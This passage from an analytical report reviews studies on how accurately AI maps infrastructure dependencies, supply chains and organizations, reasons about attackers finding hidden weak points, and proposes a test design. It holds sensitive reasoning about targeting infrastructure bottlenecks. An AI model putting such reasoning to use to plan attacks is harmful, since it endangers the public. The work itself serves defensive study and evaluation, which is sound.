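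The most direct test of AI mapping so far gave poor results. *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on one document for each of nine gas, water and electricity projects, some of them synthetic. The models had to list the components and identify which depended on which. The researchers then compared the models' combined output with a map of 284 components and 102 dependencies that people had made from the same documents.

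The models found 197 of the components in the human map, or 69%, but their list had 2,692 entries, so only about 7% of it matched. They did much worse on dependencies, proposing a little over 200, of which about four linked the right two components in the right direction. The models also rarely agreed with one another, and 215 of the 221 dependencies in the combined output came from a single model.

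The scoring was strict because a component counted only if its name almost exactly matched one on the human map, and people had left ambiguous dependencies off that map. The models were also small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and much larger ones might do far better. The pattern is still informative, because a list of components is easier to produce than a map of their dependencies, and hidden weak points lie in the dependencies. Large hubs can stand out even when three-quarters of the links are missing, but this human map had no large hubs, since it had fewer than one dependency for every two components.

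AI has done better on supply chains. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 170 million archived web pages of semiconductor companies and extract who supplies, owns or works with whom. The resulting network has more than 1,300 companies. In a check against pages that people had labelled, 88% of the pages the model marked as describing a business relationship did describe one, and the model found 70% of all such pages.

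Köse and colleagues compared the supply links in the AI's map with those in a widely used commercial database. Among companies that appeared in both, the database had 3,031 links and the AI's map had 1,692, but only 380 were in both. About 78% of the AI's links were missing from the database. Many of these missing links are probably ones that the companies had published but no single analyst had gathered in one place.

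The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many links both maps miss. The AI's map contains about one-eighth of the database's links. If it contains the same share of all links, there are about 13,500 in total, and the two maps together cover about a third of them. The true total could be higher, because both sources are probably more likely to include prominent relationships. It could also be lower, because false links and mismatched company names reduce the overlap.

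A map with a third of the links can still identify the largest suppliers, but it is poor at finding hidden bottlenecks. Suppose a company buys a part from three suppliers, and each link has a 32% chance of being on the map. About 44% of the time, the map would show exactly one supplier, falsely suggesting a bottleneck. An attacker relying on it would see many false targets.

### How well AI maps organizations

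Cables and pipelines rarely move, so an attacker can add to a map of infrastructure for years. Relationships between people and companies change faster. In the semiconductor network, the number of distinct links fell from 3,373 in 2019 to 2,996 in 2022, then recovered to 3,340 by 2024. If a fifth of the ties in an organization ended each year, only about half of the ties on a map would still exist after three years. People can also change their contacts to look less important, as described in the earlier section on hiding.

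Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, tested how much an outsider could infer about an organization from its public record, such as filings, product pages and job adverts. The test asked 128 questions about private facts, including customers, suppliers and pending deals, for 16 invented companies. Al Ameen splits a reader's score into three parts:

score = L × R + G,

where L is the share of questions whose answers the public record supports, R is the share of those that the reader gets right, and G is the share of all questions that the reader gets right only by guessing. If L is 30%, R is 80% and G is 20%, the score is 44%. Perfect reading would raise it only to 50%, because no reader can extract what the record doesn't contain.

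Six systems took the test, four of them language models. For 56 of the 128 questions, no system ever gave a correct answer. Always guessing the most common answer was right in 479 of 1,842 cases, and such guesses accounted for most of every system's score. A high score on such a test can therefore reflect knowledge of what companies are usually like, which is little help in finding one company's unusual weak point. The companies in the test were invented, and real ones may reveal more or less.

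Al Ameen also tested replacing facts with true but vaguer statements. This hid every fact that appeared in only one place from all four language models, and it took 40% less editing than deletion. An organization can do this on its own pages, but it can't edit what suppliers, customers or former staff have published.

More broadly, there is also little evidence on how accurate AI is in open-source investigation, which draws on publicly available information. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that most concerned collecting and analysing information, while few dealt with checking it. Only one measured how often a complete system invented facts, and the rate was 4% under favourable conditions.

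A 4% error rate would hardly affect a ranking of very large hubs, but it matters more for a plan that depends on many separate facts. If a plan depends on ten facts and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about two-thirds of the time.

Palmieri and colleagues also report that models do much better on knowledge tests than on realistic work. In one study, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, compared with 72% for human experts. In another, which followed the steps of a real analyst's job, no model met analysts' standards for describing complex attackers or writing reports. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the survey found no common benchmark for comparing such systems. It also found that researchers test investigative agents only in benign conditions, although an organization could plant false information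 to mislead the agents.

An AI that can question people inside an organization may learn much more. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) simulated companies in which knowledge of a data table had spread from one expert to colleagues, the way a disease spreads. An AI agent knew the formal hierarchy but not the informal contacts. It questioned employees played by language models and followed up when they mentioned someone who might know more. It recovered the full description of the table in 94.9% of 864 simulations, sometimes without speaking to the expert.

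Like acquaintance immunization, the agent's method relies on people naming others. The results suggest that hiding a central person doesn't protect what that person knows once others know it too. But the simulated employees were there to help, and the agent could approach any of them. In a real organization, an outsider would first need access, and staff might refuse to answer, lie or report the questions.

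### Weak points that no single operator can see

Each operator knows its own system best, but some weak points involve several systems. Suppose a hospital buys phone and data service from two companies so that each can back up the other. Both companies lease cable from a third, which runs the two lines through the same duct. The hospital's records show two providers, each provider's records show one leased line, and the third company doesn't know that one line is meant to back up the other. A single cut to the duct would disconnect the hospital, but none of the four organizations could tell this from its own records.

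In a simple model, an outsider who gathers enough facts about a network becomes more likely than its operators to find such a weak point. Suppose finding it requires two facts, each known to a different operator, and each operator has a 5% chance of learning the other's fact. The chance that at least one operator knows both is about 10%. An outsider who has gathered half of all such facts has a 25% chance of knowing both, and the outsider's chance exceeds the operators' only after gathering about 31% of the facts. If the weak point requires three facts, each held by a different operator, the outsider with half of the facts has a 12.5% chance of knowing all three, while the chance that at least one operator does is less than 1%.

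The web-based supply map probably covers about one-eighth of the links, well short of this level, so it would have both facts about a given weak point less than 2% of the time. But an attacker who can strike anywhere doesn't need to find a particular weak point. If there were 5,000 weak points of this kind, even that map would contain about 80, mixed with many false ones. Lohn counts the freedom to choose targets among the attacker's main advantages.

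Operators could remove the outsider's advantage by pooling their records, since together they hold both facts. But a pooled map would be worth stealing, and companies often treat their layouts as trade secrets. Government researchers, such as those at Argonne, can do some of this pooling when they study dependencies between sectors.

Operators can also be wrong about their own systems. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's offensive hacking team, as saying that designers know what they meant to install, but "we know the technologies that are actually in use in that network." Human attackers had gained this knowledge by 2016 through close, patient study of their targets. An AI could do the same work on many more networks at once, although it would still need to get inside them.

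Security companies describe a similar gap, but they have an interest in doing so. Lee (2026), who runs the industrial security company Dragos, reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that hostile groups are mapping how industrial systems control physical processes, while many operators don't monitor those systems. By his figures, organizations with full visibility contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Better monitoring may explain the difference, but organizations that can afford it probably also have more staff and better backups.

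In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky writes that the possible extent of failures in digital infrastructure is "not well understood" and wants the systems behind AI mapped and stress-tested. Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, works for Exiger, which sells software for assessing supply-chain risk. The Carnegie paper also gives a reason to expect new blind spots. Utilities and transport increasingly depend on AI, which in turn depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. Older maps would miss these dependencies, many of which lead to a few large companies.

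### Finding weak points faster than anyone can fix them

If an AI finds 100 weak points a month and engineers can fix 20, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 960 after a year. Defenders with access to the AI's results would know about every one, so the danger would come from a shortage of engineers, money and time. Better mapping by defenders would lengthen the list without speeding up repairs.

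Whether the backlog keeps growing depends on how many flaws exist. If a system has 1,000 flaws and gains no new ones, fixing 20 a month would remove them all in 50 months. Lohn thinks defenders with AI might find and fix most flaws this way, and that designers could make some systems provably secure. But AI may also add new flaws by speeding up software development. Attackers can also search public software for flaws on their own computers, where defenders cannot detect the search.

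Some fixes also take longer than others. One software patch can protect every copy of a program, once its users install it. Lohn notes that hardware flaws can be hard to patch. A second power line may take years to build, and publishing the need for it shows attackers where to look. Lohn also lists defenders' heavier bureaucracy and their need to keep systems reliable among attackers' advantages, and both slow repairs.

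Defenders don't have to fix everything if a few fixes would remove most of the risk. In a network like Xiao and Xiao's Internet model, where partly protecting 32 hubs made a large difference, an AI that ranked weak points well would greatly help defenders, even if they could fix only a few each year. The backlog of unfixed weak points matters more in a network like the router map, where no short list of fixes is enough.

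### A test that could settle the question

A good test would compare what an AI can find with what the operators already know, and check both against the truth. The comparison by Nurjahan and colleagues doesn't do this, because people and models worked from the same documents, and neither map could be relied on to include a dependency that the documents left out. A fuller test would use one region and several kinds of infrastructure:

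1. Each operator maps its own system and the outside services it relies on.
2. An AI builds a map from the records an outsider could obtain.
3. A skilled human team does the same with the same records.
4. Inspectors establish the real connections, loads and backups.
5. Researchers choose the same number of removals from each map and simulate the damage on the real network.

They would also choose removals from a map that pools all the operators' records. Suppose that the worst attack planned from any single operator's map cuts off 30% of demand, while the AI's plan cuts off 45%. If a plan made from the pooled map also cuts off 45%, the AI has found weak points that defenders could see by sharing their records. If that plan cuts off only 30%, the AI has found weak points that even cooperating defenders would miss. The human team serves as a control, because if skilled people could produce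 the same plan, the AI has no advantage except perhaps speed.

The number of false targets also matters. If an AI lists 1,000 weak points and only 20 are real, an attacker with five strikes has little chance of success unless the AI ranks the real ones near the top. Researchers could then give the operators the list and repeat the test six months later to see how many of the real weak points remained open.

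A test on a real region would create a dangerous document, so researchers might start with an artificial region. To learn which facts a system could recover, Al Ameen wrote known facts into copies of the invented companies' records and followed each one through the analysis. Using the same method, researchers could plant known weak points in the artificial region and divide the evidence for each among several operators' records. This test would measure how well an AI combines scattered facts, but it would leave out the undocumented connections that real systems accumulate over decades.
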